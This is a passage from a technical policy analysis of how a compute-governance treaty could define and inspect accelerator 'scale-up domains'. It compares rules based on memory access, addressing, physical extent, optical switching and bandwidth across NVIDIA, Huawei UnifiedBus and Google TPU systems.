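An RDMA read also copies from memory to memory, but through network cards. Software on A's side writes a request into a queue and alerts A's card, which fetches the request and sends it to B's card. B's card reads the data without involving B's processor. When the data comes back, A's card writes it to memory and adds a record that the transfer is complete. The software has to keep checking for that record. The host processor often manages the queue even when the data goes straight from one GPU's memory to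 another's.

With message passing, B's program has to run a send and A's program has to run a matching receive. If B is busy with something else, A has to wait.

In *OpenURMA*, Li (2026) simulated a processor fetching 64 bytes from another machine. A load over UnifiedBus took about 500 nanoseconds, while an RDMA read over Ethernet took 2,186. About 1,500 nanoseconds of the RDMA time was spent crossing PCI Express four times between the processor and its network card. Li wrote both implementations, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of those models, although they reproduced the published delay of a real NVIDIA card to within 5%.

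The 1.7-microsecond saving hardly matters for training. One tensor-parallel transfer in the small example from Avesani and colleagues is 50 MB. Sending it through a 100 GB/s network card takes at least 500 microseconds, so the saving is about 0.3%. Xu and colleagues write that tensor, expert and data parallelism commonly need bulk copies and collective operations, while loads and stores suit small items such as synchronisation signals.

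The saving from direct memory access matters more for inference, which most treaty proposals would permit, than for the training they want to restrict. Xu and colleagues estimate that fast inference with Llama 3.1 405B leaves only 4 to 10 microseconds for each collective operation.

### Too narrow for TPUs, too broad for RDMA

A narrow version of the memory rule would count only loads and stores. This would exclude Google's TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for its own data centres. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's compiler and runtime software generate the communication between TPUs, and public descriptions show no general way for a program to access another chip's memory. The current generation, Ironwood, links up to 9,216 chips, but under the narrow rule each chip would be its own domain. The rule would also exclude Intel's Gaudi 3, because it uses RDMA even inside the server.

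A broader definition could include puts, gets and RDMA. It would probably cover TPUs, since Google's Pallas, a tool for writing low-level TPU programs, has an operation that copies data into another TPU's memory. But it would also cover every RDMA network. Microsoft's 4,608-GPU Azure cluster would count as a single domain, because any GPU can access any other's memory over InfiniBand.

As a compromise, drafters might count only transfers that an accelerator starts without its host processor. This would have separated NVLink from InfiniBand fairly well a few years ago, but NVIDIA's communication library NCCL now includes GPU-initiated networking, which lets code running on a GPU start RDMA transfers. This helps mixture-of-experts models, because each token's destination is determined only during the computation, and going back to the host processor every time would add delay.

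NCCL can do this in two ways. The GPU can instruct a suitable network card directly, or it can leave requests in a shared queue for a program on the host processor to pass on. The GPU code can look much the same in both cases. Under the compromise rule, a cluster that used the first method would be one domain of thousands of GPUs, and switching to the second would split it into separate racks, even though the cabling stayed the same.

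| System | Accelerators on the fast fabric | Domain if only loads and stores count | Domain if any remote read or write counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure cluster | 72 per rack | 72 | 4,608 |
| Helios, first systems | 72 per rack | 72 | The whole cluster |
| Gaudi 3 server | 8 | 1 | The whole cluster |
| Google Ironwood | Up to 9,216 | 1 | Up to 9,216 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that software could eventually use similar operations for both kinds of network and choose the route automatically. The two routes would still differ in bandwidth, delay and how they fail. A rule based only on the operations would leave out those differences, which are the reason engineers distinguish scale-up from scale-out.

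### Access that software can switch off

Even in an NVL72, the GPUs do not share a single pool of memory. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, which controls the memory in that tray. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (Fatima, Ta and Beckmann, 2026) describes how NVLink and UALink let a GPU read memory that belongs to a different operating system. The requesting GPU's hardware first translates the program's address into a network address. The target GPU then translates that network address into an address in its own memory.

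Fatima and colleagues simulated the delay from these lookups in pods of 8 to 64 GPUs, with four GPUs in each server. A 1 MB all-to-all exchange took up to 1.4 times as long as it would have with instant lookups, and a 16 MB exchange took about 1.1 times as long. The slowdown is smaller for larger transfers because the hardware keeps recent translations and can reuse them.

For a treaty, the lookup tables matter more than the delay. Software fills them in, and a read fails if the target has no valid entry for the address, even when the cables are in place. An operator could clear the entries before an inspection and restore them afterwards. The rule would therefore have to cover accelerators that could read each other's memory after a change of settings, as well as those that already can.

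An inspector could test this with a small program, running on one accelerator, that tries to load a value from the memory of each of the others. If a load succeeds, those two chips are clearly in the same domain. If it fails, the operator may only have changed the settings, so the inspector would also need documents on what the hardware supports.

Those documents are incomplete. In *Link Wars*, Borrill (2026) argues that no major fabric has a full specification that outsiders can test, and that NVLink's rules for ordering and failures are internal to NVIDIA. Borrill is developing a rival link standard, and the criticism seems too strong for UALink, whose specification defines ordering and completion, according to Xu and colleagues. An inspector also wouldn't need most of these details, only whether the hardware supports remote loads and how many chips those loads can reach. NVIDIA's public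 programming guides cover the first.

### One protocol for every scale

UnifiedBus is meant to remove the division between a server's internal bus and the network outside, according to 01.me (2025), a blog by Bojie Li, who also wrote *OpenURMA*. All devices on UnifiedBus are equals, and any of them can access another's memory with loads and stores, without involving the remote processor.

Wei's Huawei slides, *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, list the protocols that UnifiedBus is meant to cover, including PCI Express and NVLink inside the server and InfiniBand and RoCE outside it. In such a converged fabric, a chip could use any of its fast ports for any of the purposes these protocols serve, without converting between protocols.

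In the presentation *UB-mesh*, Liao (2025), chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, expects these systems to grow from eight chips to a million and from a single rack to a whole data centre. Over the same period, Liao expects bandwidth per chip to rise to 10 Tbit/s and loads and stores to replace asynchronous copies. If Huawei achieved all of this, an entire data centre would count as one domain under the memory rule. That might be correct if every chip kept its full bandwidth across the building, but the data centre would still count as one domain if bandwidth fell sharply between racks.

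UnifiedBus makes memory access on this scale more practical by shrinking the connection records that a network card must store. An RDMA card normally keeps a separate record for each pair of local application and remote endpoint. For 1,024 applications and 1,024 endpoints, Li calculates that these records take up about 537 MB, far more than a card can store on its chip. UnifiedBus keeps one record per application and another per remote machine, which reduces the total to about 110 KB in Li's design. This largely removes one reason to keep closely connected groups small.

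The systems Huawei has deployed are much smaller than the ones it plans. It calls a scale-up domain a SuperPoD and a group of SuperPoDs a SuperCluster.

| System | Accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 SuperPoD | Up to 384 | More than 300 deployed by September 2025 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | Announced for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | Announced; its chip is due in the fourth quarter of 2027 |
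| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | More than 500,000 | Announced |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | About a million | Announced for 2027 |

The deployment figure comes from a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, which 张 (2025) covered in *华为全联接大会* for the Chinese outlet Huanqiu. Huawei had more than 20 customers for the Atlas 900, which is also the basis of its CloudMatrix 384. 明 (2025), reporting on the same event, gave the launch date for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and the sizes of the two SuperClusters.

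An Atlas 950 would have 21 times as many accelerators as an Atlas 900, all still in one SuperPoD. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives similar limits for the protocol, with more than 10,000 accelerators in a SuperPoD and up to a million in a future SuperCluster. Huawei's products therefore still separate SuperPoDs from SuperClusters, even though one protocol is meant to serve both.

### Loads and stores on Ascend chips

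Huawei published version 2.0 of the UnifiedBus specification in September 2025 and version 2.1 a year later. The protocol includes loads and stores, which Li implemented from section 8.3 of the 2025 specification. Wei describes UnifiedBus as a combination of load/store, RDMA and remote procedure calls, which let one program run a function in another.

It is less clear whether a program running on one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators can use them. Xu and colleagues reviewed the public material in November 2026, after version 2.1 came out. They found evidence that dedicated engines on the chip copy data and carry out collective operations, but nothing establishing that the chip supports ordinary remote loads and stores. They also warned that a protocol can define a read or write that no accelerator has an instruction for.

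Li writes that the Ascend 950 has hardware for loads and stores as well as queued transfers. But the loads Li describes come from a general-purpose processor, and Li tested an independent implementation rather than Huawei's chip. Both sources could be right if a host processor can use loads and stores on remote memory while the accelerators rely on copy engines.

In that case, the narrow memory rule might put all of the Atlas 950's host processors in one domain, but it would make each of the 8,192 accelerators a separate domain. A treaty could avoid this odd result by also counting copy engines, but RDMA cards are copy engines too, so the domain would again include the whole scale-out network.

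### A domain as a set of addresses

The second rule follows Xu and colleagues, who require a domain to share addressing, routing and management. Under this rule, there is no need to decide which operations count. It fits an NVL72 well because NVIDIA's management software assigns the addresses and routes for all 72 GPUs. It also fits TPUs because it does not depend on loads and stores.

However, Xu and colleagues refer to a "scale-up fabric", so their definition assumes the reader already knows which fabrics are scale-up. Without those words, the definition would also describe InfiniBand. An InfiniBand network has a subnet manager, which gives each port a 16-bit local address and programs the switches. Packets that cross into another subnet use a 128-bit global address. A cluster of thousands of GPUs on one subnet would then count as a single scale-up domain.

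UnifiedBus has a very similar structure. Packets can use a 32-bit address within a domain and a 128-bit address between domains. A central fabric manager and one or more controllers assign addresses, map the connections between devices and fill in the switches' forwarding tables.

The 32-bit short address does little to limit the size of a domain, because it allows about 4.3 billion addresses. UALink's identifiers are much shorter and limit a domain to 1,024 accelerators. A regulator could treat that number as a real ceiling, at least until a new version of UALink changed the format.

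The manager does not always cover the whole machine either. On Google's TPU clusters, the software that assigns addresses and routes runs inside each user's job, so under a literal reading of the rule, a domain would begin and end with each job. The same 4,096 chips could be one domain when running a single job and 64 domains of 64 chips when split evenly among 64 jobs.

To find where a UnifiedBus domain ends, an inspector would have to check how each port is set up, not just look at the cables. UnifiedBus has its own link coding and error correction, but it also has an electrical mode that complies with the Ethernet standard, so it can probably share cables and other parts with Ethernet equipment.

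### UnifiedBus over Ethernet

UnifiedBus can also run over an ordinary Ethernet network between domains. Three Huawei engineers submitted a draft specifying this, *UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE)* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), to the internet's main standards body in July. It keeps the upper layers of UnifiedBus and replaces the lower ones with standard internet and Ethernet headers.

A chip or network card can create Ethernet packets itself, or a special switch at the edge of the domain can convert native packets as they leave. If both domains have such a switch, the accelerators at either end can keep using native UnifiedBus. According to Wei, Huawei also has a prototype scale-out network that supports UnifiedBus over Ethernet, with more than ten network cards and more than ten switches. The draft and the prototype show that the method exists, but not that it is in large commercial use.

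The transport layer might provide a real boundary between SuperPoDs. Xu and colleagues describe two transport modes in UnifiedBus, one reliable and ordered, the other unreliable and unordered. The Huawei draft adds a third, compact mode and an option to omit the transport layer. Only the reliable and unreliable modes work over Ethernet. Wei's slides describe loads and stores as bypassing the transport layer, so in that form they could not cross Ethernet, though RDMA-style transfers could.

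This boundary would fall at the edge of each SuperPoD when Ethernet connects them, and it would depend on the protocol rather than an operator's choice. It may not last, because the draft does not forbid loads and stores over the reliable mode, and its stated aim is to extend UnifiedBus's remote-memory features across Ethernet. Two SuperPoDs joined by native UnifiedBus links would not have this boundary.

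Addresses are less useful for finding a domain's edge. When a domain uses a converting switch, Li and colleagues require its internal packets to carry a standard internet header from the start. The switch removes some extra UnifiedBus fields and keeps that header, so the packet has the same address on both sides. Internet addresses are 32 bits long in IPv4 and 128 bits long in IPv6, so a 32-bit address is not a reliable sign of internal traffic.

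### Settings as evidence

An operator could use the addressing rule to make a large domain look like many small ones. Suppose a treaty limits domains to 72 accelerators, and an operator owns an Atlas 950 with 8,192. The operator could set up 114 managed domains of up to 72 chips each and use 128-bit addresses between them, without changing any links. The longer source and destination addresses would add 24 bytes to each packet, about 0.6% of a 4,096-byte transfer. If loads and stores stopped working between the new domains, some programs would slow down, but large training transfers could use copy engines instead.

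Inspectors could not treat such a division as suspicious in itself, because operators have good reasons to divide a fabric. A cloud company, for example, may want to rent parts of one machine to different customers. Xu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's Fabric Manager can split an NVLink domain into isolated partitions. UALink's "Virtual Pods" give each customer a subset of the accelerators, and routing tables in the switches keep the subsets apart. In both cases, the operator can change the division through management software.

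UnifiedBus also has partitions. Each packet can carry a 24-bit partition number, and native switches block communication between endpoints with different numbers. Ethernet's equivalent, the VLAN number, has only 12 bits, so by default the converting switch keeps only the last 12 bits of the partition number.

Partitions 5 and 4,101 both become VLAN 5, because 4,101 is 4,096 plus 5. At the other end, a second switch would turn VLAN 5 back into partition 5. Chips in partition 4,101 of one SuperPoD could then communicate with chips in partition 5 of another, even though the partitions are listed as separate. The Huawei draft tells administrators to avoid collisions within a domain and warns that mapping mistakes could break the isolation. An operator could also adjust the mapping to create such a connection on purpose.

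An inspector could ask for the fabric manager's records, compare them with the switches' forwarding tables and try to send test packets between partitions. This would catch careless violations and some deliberate ones, but the operator could still restore the old settings the next day. Frequent remote checks would make that riskier for the operator, but the inspector would have to trust the software that reports the settings.

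It would be better to count the largest domain an operator could create by changing settings alone, much as the export rule for equipment that joins computers considers the largest configuration in a product family. Inspectors would then count all 8,192 accelerators in the Atlas 950, however many partitions the operator had set up. But they would also count every accelerator on an InfiniBand subnet, unless the treaty excluded slower networks in another way.

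### What each rule would cover

Both rules have serious problems with what they include or leave out. The narrow memory rule works for NVLink and UALink, including UALink over Ethernet, but misses some of the largest systems, such as Google's 9,216-chip Ironwood. The addressing rule includes Ironwood, although the domain's size may vary from job to job. It also needs a separate exemption to exclude InfiniBand.

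Memory access is easier to inspect than addressing. A successful load from another chip's memory is hard to fake and reveals nothing about the operator's model or data. A treaty could use a single successful load as proof that two accelerators share a domain, as long as it does not treat a failed load as proof that they don't. Address and partition records are useful for understanding a network, but they are too easy to change to serve as proof.

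The memory rule could be evaded with little loss of training efficiency, because copy engines can move large blocks of data about as efficiently as loads and stores. A vendor could leave remote loads out of its next accelerator and, judging by Google's TPUs, large training runs would still be possible. The addressing rule is even easier to evade if the treaty accepts the operator's current settings. If the treaty counts the largest possible domain, the operator would have to disconnect cables or replace switches.

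Neither rule is tied to a product or a speed, so the wording could last a long time, but the boundary it gives would still change with the hardware. GPU-initiated networking has already brought scale-out networks closer to meeting the memory rule, and UnifiedBus could extend loads and stores to thousands of accelerators. Of the limits considered here, UALink's 1,024-accelerator ceiling is the most dependable because an operator cannot raise it by changing a setting, but it is more than 14 times the size of an NVL72.

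## Optical switching and definitions by physical extent

An inspector can check physical limits more easily than addresses or memory settings, because racks and cables are visible. A treaty could define a scale-up domain as ending at the edge of a rack or a chassis, the metal case around one server or tray. The limit could instead be based on the number of accelerators attached to one tier of switches, or set where copper cables meet optical fibre.

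The chassis rule already fails, because it splits an NVL72 into 18 domains. The other three rules correctly give one domain of 72 GPUs. They agree because the same few engineering limits kept NVIDIA's domains within one rack, one tier and the reach of a copper cable.

### Why the limits coincided

Copper cable has a shorter reach at higher speeds. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) puts the reach of passive copper at about one metre at 224 Gbit/s per lane and tens of centimetres at 448 Gbit/s. One metre is just enough to connect the trays at the top and bottom of a rack to switches in the middle. Retimers, which are chips that clean up a signal and resend it, extend the reach but use more power and add delay.

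Switches run out of ports at about the same size. FiberMall's *GB200 Interconnect Architecture Analysis* points out that each of the 18 NVLink switch chips in a GB200 NVL72 has 72 ports, and that the 72 GPUs occupy all of them. That leaves no ports for another GPU or a second tier of switches.

The accelerator sets a third limit. Its links leave along the edge of the chip, which engineers call the shoreline, and high-bandwidth memory needs much of the same edge. The chip therefore has no room for a direct link to each of several hundred others, so a large domain needs either switches or chips that forward each other's traffic.

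NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, shows how hard it is to go further with copper alone. It would hold 144 GPUs, twice as many as an NVL72. Connecting them would take more than 20,000 cables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), compared with about 5,000 in the current rack. NVIDIA plans to use a rigid circuit board instead, which trade analyses describe as having 78 layers and covering almost a square metre.

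### Racks, tiers and cables come apart

The three rules give different answers for other systems, including some from NVIDIA.

| System | One rack | One switch tier | Copper links only | Accelerators on the scale-up fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Ethernet rack of eight-GPU Rubin servers | 256 | 256 | 256 | 8 |
| Groq 3 LPX, four racks | 256 | No switches | 1,024 | 1,024 |
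| Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 576 |
| Google TPU v4 pod | 64 | No packet switches | 64 | 4,096 |

The second row describes a rack that NVIDIA offers with up to 256 Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers. A copper backplane connects the servers to a single tier of Ethernet switches. All three physical rules would count 256 GPUs as one domain, although NVLink only connects them in groups of eight. A cap of 72 would therefore prohibit this rack but allow an NVL72, even though the NVL72 is much better suited to tensor parallelism across a large group.

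The third row uses inference chips that NVIDIA licensed from the start-up Groq. Each rack holds 256 chips, wired to one another without switches. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes further links that join up to four racks. These links run at only 100 Gbit/s per lane, so copper cables with built-in electronics can reach the next rack. The copper rule therefore gives a larger domain when the links are slower. Drafters would also have to decide whether a cable with built-in electronics counts as copper.

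Copper can also join racks of GPUs. Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to connect two Kyber racks with copper to form a domain of 288 GPUs. NVIDIA also considered placing two 72-GPU racks back to back, but reportedly dropped the idea after its largest customers objected to running two linked cabinets as a single unit.

The tier rule suits native UALink, whose specification forbids links between switches. But it indicates little about physical size, because a UALink domain of 1,024 accelerators would fill 14 racks of 72. The rule would also split an ordinary scale-out network of 131,072 accelerators, built from Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chips, into 512 domains of 256, one for each leaf switch, although none of those groups has a fast fabric of its own.

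The definition of one tier is also debatable. Xu and colleagues count logical levels of switching and allow one level to consist of several chips acting as a single switch. A vendor could put two levels of chips in one box, sell it as a large switch and argue that the network has one tier. An inspector would have to open the box or study its design to dispute that claim.

### NVL576 and its uncertain schedule

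NVIDIA's planned NVL576 joins eight racks, each with 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs, into one NVLink domain. Copper carries the traffic inside each rack, and optical links connect the racks through a second layer of switches. NVIDIA calls the network "all-to-all", meaning that any GPU can reach any other over NVLink. Under all three physical rules, NVL576 would still count as eight domains of 72 GPUs.

NVIDIA has a working prototype, Polyphe, made from older GB200 racks. The finished system is not on sale yet because Rubin Ultra is due in 2027. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues expected NVL576 to be "low volume for test purposes". In July their firm, SemiAnalysis, reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028 by problems with the circuit board, and that NVL576 would probably also be late or ship in small numbers.

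NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say whether it meant the original dates. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) also reported the denial. If SemiAnalysis is right, NVIDIA's largest widely available domain in 2027 will still be one rack of 72 GPUs, and the rack rule would fit its main product for another year or two.

The number in "NVL576" has also changed from a count of dies to a count of packages. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026), NVIDIA first used the name in 2025 for a single rack of 144 GPU packages with four compute dies in each. The current NVL576 has 576 packages in eight racks. A treaty that capped the number of accelerators in a rack would have to specify whether the cap applied to packages or dies, and a vendor could respond to a cap on packages by putting more silicon in each one.

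### Machines that are already larger than a rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is already in use. Its 384 accelerators span several racks and connect through two tiers of UnifiedBus switches, in a fabric that Xu and colleagues describe as "full-optical". Each chip is weaker than an NVIDIA B200, but by the per-chip figures Xu and colleagues give, the whole machine has about 1.8 times the 16-bit computing speed of 72 B200s. The copper rule would exempt this machine because it would treat each accelerator, or at most the few that share a circuit board, as a separate domain.

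Google's TPU pods fit the rules even less well. Ironwood connects up to 9,216 chips in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are joined so that every chip has direct links to six neighbours. Chips forward data to more distant chips through the ones in between. The tier rule does not apply because there are no tiers of packet switches to count.

*Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes how Google has assembled its training pods since TPU v4. The basic unit is a 4×4×4 cube of 64 chips, with electrical wiring inside and optical links on its six faces. An Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips has 144 of these cubes. Under the copper rule, each cube would be a separate domain, even though the torus continues from one cube to the next.

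Google's newer inference chip, the TPU 8i, uses a different layout with the same problem. NAND Research reports that copper connects groups of 32 chips and that optical circuit switches join 36 groups into a pod of 1,152. Data crosses the pod in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a similar torus. Under the copper rule, the scale-up domain would end at 32 chips, even though Google redesigned the network to reduce the number of hops across all 1,152.

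### The case for photonic links

Madhavan and colleagues argue that domains joined by copper cannot grow much beyond one rack, or about 72 to 144 GPUs, and that photonic links would allow more than 1,152. All of them work for Lightmatter, which sells such links.

Most optical links today use pluggable transceivers, which are modules at the edge of the tray. The electrical signal crosses a circuit board from the chip to the module, which converts it to light. Co-packaged optics move the conversion into the same package as the chip. Lightmatter's version stacks the chip on top of the optical parts, so links can leave from anywhere on the chip's surface instead of only from its edge. One fibre carries traffic in both directions and replaces four copper wires, which lets about eight times as many links fit in the same width. A fibre can also reach a kilometre.

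This argument's claim about copper is sound. Xu and colleagues also write that passive copper at 200 Gbit/s per lane cannot span the usual distance between racks without retimers. But crossing that distance does not require Lightmatter's technology, since Google used transceivers at the edge of each tray to connect 4,096 chips in TPU v4.

The benefits Madhavan and colleagues report come from simulations of prefill, the step in which a model reads the user's prompt. With million-token prompts and up to 1,152 GPUs, the optical system was up to 2.3 times as fast. It also had four times the bandwidth per GPU, so it is hard to tell how much the larger domain contributed. With 8,000-token prompts, both systems fitted in 72 GPUs, and the optical one was still up to 2.2 times as fast.

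Cost and reliability have slowed the move to optics. Xu and colleagues cite reports that the optical cables now common in data centres fail up to a hundred times as often as short copper ones. Patel and colleagues summarise NVIDIA's approach as using optics only where it cannot use copper. Copper will probably remain inside racks for several more years, while fibre connects more racks into larger domains.

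### How an optical circuit switch works

Fibre lets a domain spread over many racks. An optical circuit switch also lets the operator rearrange it without moving a cable. In a TPU pod, data travels from a chip on the face of one cube to a chip on another in four steps:

1. The first chip sends an electrical signal to the edge of its tray, where a transceiver turns it into light.
2. A fibre carries the light to a port on the optical switch.
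3. Small movable mirrors inside the switch direct the beam to another port.
4. A second fibre carries the light to the other cube, where a transceiver turns it back into an electrical signal.

The switch does not read packets, look up addresses or store data, so the two chips communicate as if one cable joined them. Software gives a chip a different neighbour by tilting the mirrors. Traffic on the link has to stop while the mirrors move. Rearranging a pod takes about ten seconds, which is quick enough between jobs but far too slow for each message.

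The wiring determines which rearrangements are possible. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a pod of 64 cubes and 48 optical switches. Each face of a cube has 16 optical links, so each cube has 96. Matching links on opposite faces connect to the same switch, so each cube has 48 pairs of links, one pair per switch. Each switch therefore uses two ports per cube, and its 128 working ports serve exactly 64 cubes.

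### The same chips in two arrangements

Suppose an operator has four of these cubes, A, B, C and D, and a job that needs all 256 chips. The operator joins the cubes in a ring from west to east. The next day, the operator has three smaller jobs, one that needs 128 chips and two that need 64 each. The table shows how the mirrors connect the ports on one of the 16 switches that handle the east-west direction.

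| Port | Connected to, for the large job | Connected to, for the three small jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A, east face | B, west face | B, west face |
| B, east face | C, west face | A, west face |
| C, east face | D, west face | C, west face |
| D, east face | A, west face | D, west face |

On the first day, the links run from A through B, C and D and back to A, forming one torus of 4 by 4 by 16 chips. On the second day, A and B form a ring of two, while C and D each loop back to themselves. Three connections change on each of the 16 switches, or 48 connections in all. The other 32 switches do not change, because in the other two directions each cube connects only to itself on both days.

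The operator has turned one domain of 256 chips into three domains, with no fast path between them. A full pod of 64 cubes could likewise form a single domain of 4,096 chips for one training run, then split into one domain of 2,048, one of 1,024 and sixteen of 64.

If a treaty capped domains at 128 chips, an inspector would find a violation on the first day and none on the second, even though the same chips, fibres and switches were in the same places. The domain's boundary is now a setting that the operator can change, so a visit establishes only how the machine is configured at that moment.

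Partitions in NVLink and UALink switches raise a similar problem. Optical separation is more complete, because no light passes between the groups, but software can undo it just as easily. An inspector cannot see which way the mirrors point, because they are inside the switch. The inspector would have to read the settings through the operator's software or send test signals between cubes.

Frequent changes would not be evidence of cheating either. Large pods always contain some broken parts, and optical switches let the operator replace a failed cube with any healthy one in the pod. ServeTheHome lists redundancy and reliability as benefits of the switches in Google's TPU 8t, which has a scale-up domain of 9,600 chips. A treaty that required a fixed arrangement would take away these benefits.

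### Counting ports and fibres

The mirrors can only connect fibres that reach the same switch, so two TPU v4 pods with separate sets of switches cannot become one domain, however the mirrors are set. An inspector can therefore determine the largest domain that the installed equipment could form, even if the current domains are much smaller.

A treaty would need separate terms for the two sizes. The configured domain is the group of accelerators connected at a particular moment. The largest possible domain is the biggest group the operator could connect without moving a cable or adding hardware. In the four-cube example, the configured domain shrinks from 256 chips to 128 overnight, but the largest possible domain stays at 256, assuming the switches serve no other cubes.

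For a TPU v4 pod, the inspector would count the ports on a switch and divide by two, since each cube needs two ports on every switch. The 128 working ports support 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. Each switch also has eight spare ports for tests and repairs. If the operator could use those for ordinary traffic, the pod could hold four more cubes, for a total of 4,352 chips. Google's newer pods must have either larger switches or a different layout, because 144 cubes would need 288 ports per switch under the TPU v4 design.

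The same method shows that no setting can make a GB200 NVL72's domain larger than 72 GPUs, because all 72 ports on every switch chip are in use. To enlarge it, the operator would have to replace the switch trays, which an inspector could notice on the next visit. In an NVL576, the inspector would look for the optical links between racks. Unplugging them would leave eight domains of 72 GPUs, and a seal on the empty ports would show whether anyone had reconnected the links.

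Counting works only if the inspector finds every fibre. A cable between the switches of two pods might join the pods, so counting the ports in one room is not enough. As with the addressing rule, the treaty would also need another way to exclude the scale-out network, since network cards use fibre too.

A limit on the largest possible domain would also restrict operators who only run small jobs. Google could comply by wiring its cubes to separate sets of switches, but each group would then need its own spares. The TPU v4 paper shows that when each job takes a quarter of the pod, only three jobs fit, because the operator must keep some cubes free to replace failed ones. The last quarter serves as a reserve for all three. If each quarter had its own switches, a single broken cube would prevent that quarter from running a full-size job, even with healthy cubes idle elsewhere.

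### The four tests

The rack, tier and copper rules can draw a domain too large or too small. They would count 256 GPUs on an Ethernet backplane as one domain and divide an NVL576 into eight. The copper rule is the worst for large machines because it would split Ironwood into 144 pieces and exempt CloudMatrix 384 almost entirely. Counting the largest possible domain handles Ironwood, CloudMatrix and NVL576 correctly, provided the treaty already identifies their fabrics as scale-up.

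The rack rule is the easiest definition to check, and an inspector could apply it from photographs. Checking tiers or copper links requires looking at the cabling, but reveals nothing about the operator's models. Optical switches make the configured domain hard to verify between visits. The largest possible domain changes only when someone alters the hardware, so periodic visits and seals are a much better way to verify it.

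An operator could escape the copper rule by using fibre inside the rack as well as between racks. Madhavan and colleagues put the energy use of pluggable optics at more than 20 picojoules per bit, compared with about 5 for copper. If every NVLink connection in a GB300 NVL72 used such optics at full speed, the rack would draw roughly 220 watts more per GPU, counting transmission both to and from the switch. The rack already draws almost 2,000 watts per GPU, so evasion would raise the power bill by about a tenth. The operator would also have to pay for the optics and make repairs more often. A large developer could afford that, and Lightmatter's energy figures suggest that co-packaged optics would eliminate the extra power use.

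The tier rule has a stranger loophole. An operator could add a second tier of switches, which would reduce the number of accelerators on each first-tier switch. The domain would then shrink under the legal definition even as it actually grew. This is expensive, since a second tier triples the number of switches in Vallis's example, but NVIDIA already plans to bear that kind of cost for NVL576.

Copper's reach falls as lanes get faster. At 448 Gbit/s, passive copper would no longer span a rack, so domains defined by the copper rule would shrink even as fibre made the actual domains larger. Kyber is also meant to double the number of GPUs in a rack, so a rack is not a fixed unit of size either. A rule based on the largest possible domain does not depend on distance or rack size, but inspectors would have to repeat the count whenever an operator installed new switches.

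## Definitions by speed and by workload

Counting the largest possible domain and applying the addressing rule both require an existing way to distinguish a scale-up fabric from an ordinary network. Speed is the obvious way to do this. A treaty could count accelerators as one domain if each can send data to the others faster than some limit, or it could put the edge wherever bandwidth drops sharply. Either definition would include edges that a protocol rule misses, such as the edge of a Gaudi 3 server.

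### The gap in current machines

The table compares one accelerator's one-way bandwidth inside and outside its domain, in GB/s. The last column gives the round-trip time between two GPUs over NVLink.

| Accelerator | Inside | Outside | Ratio | Round trip inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 300 | 25 | 12 | 2.20 µs |
| NVIDIA H100 | 450 | 50 | 9 | 2.13 µs (H200) |
| NVIDIA H800 | 200 | 50 | 4 | – |
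| NVIDIA B200 | 900 | 50 | 18 | 2.80 µs |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 900 | 100 | 9 | – |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | – |
| AMD MI455X (Helios) | 1,800 | 300 | 6 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (CloudMatrix 384) | about 390 | 50 | about 8 | – |
| Google Ironwood | 600 | 12.5 | 48 | – |

The Blackwell figures match those of Madhavan and colleagues. For Rubin, they assumed 100 GB/s outside the domain, based on roadmap reports, but NVIDIA has announced 200 GB/s (1.6 Tbit/s) per GPU. The Helios figure is a maximum from AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) and requires three network cards per GPU.

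Every machine in the table has a gap, so an inspector could find an edge in each. Finding one speed that marks the edge in all of them is much harder. For example, the network cards in a Helios rack carry 300 GB/s per GPU, the same as NVLink in an A100 server and more than NVLink in an H800 server.

Some of the gap results from a design choice. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe separate networks for traffic inside the machine (UnifiedBus) and between machines (RoCE). They note that UnifiedBus could have done both jobs, but Huawei chose RoCE so that existing software would keep working. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes UnifiedBus as having "several times higher bandwidth than RoCE", so a later version that used UnifiedBus throughout might have a much smaller drop in bandwidth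 between machines.

A treaty would also have to specify how to measure speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and Prasanna's *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) both compare two-way NVLink speeds with one-way speeds for other links, which doubles the ratio. The ratio also depends on how many network cards the operator buys. NVLink is nine times as fast as InfiniBand for an H100 with its own 400 Gbit/s card, but 72 times as fast if eight GPUs share one card.

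### Whether the gap is closing

NVIDIA's ratio of NVLink speed to network card speed has gone from 12 to 9, to 18, and back to 9. It jumped with the B200 because NVLink doubled in speed a generation before the network cards did. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, NVLink became six times as fast (about 35% a year) and the cards eight times as fast (about 41% a year). At those rates, the cards would take more than 40 years to catch up with NVLink.

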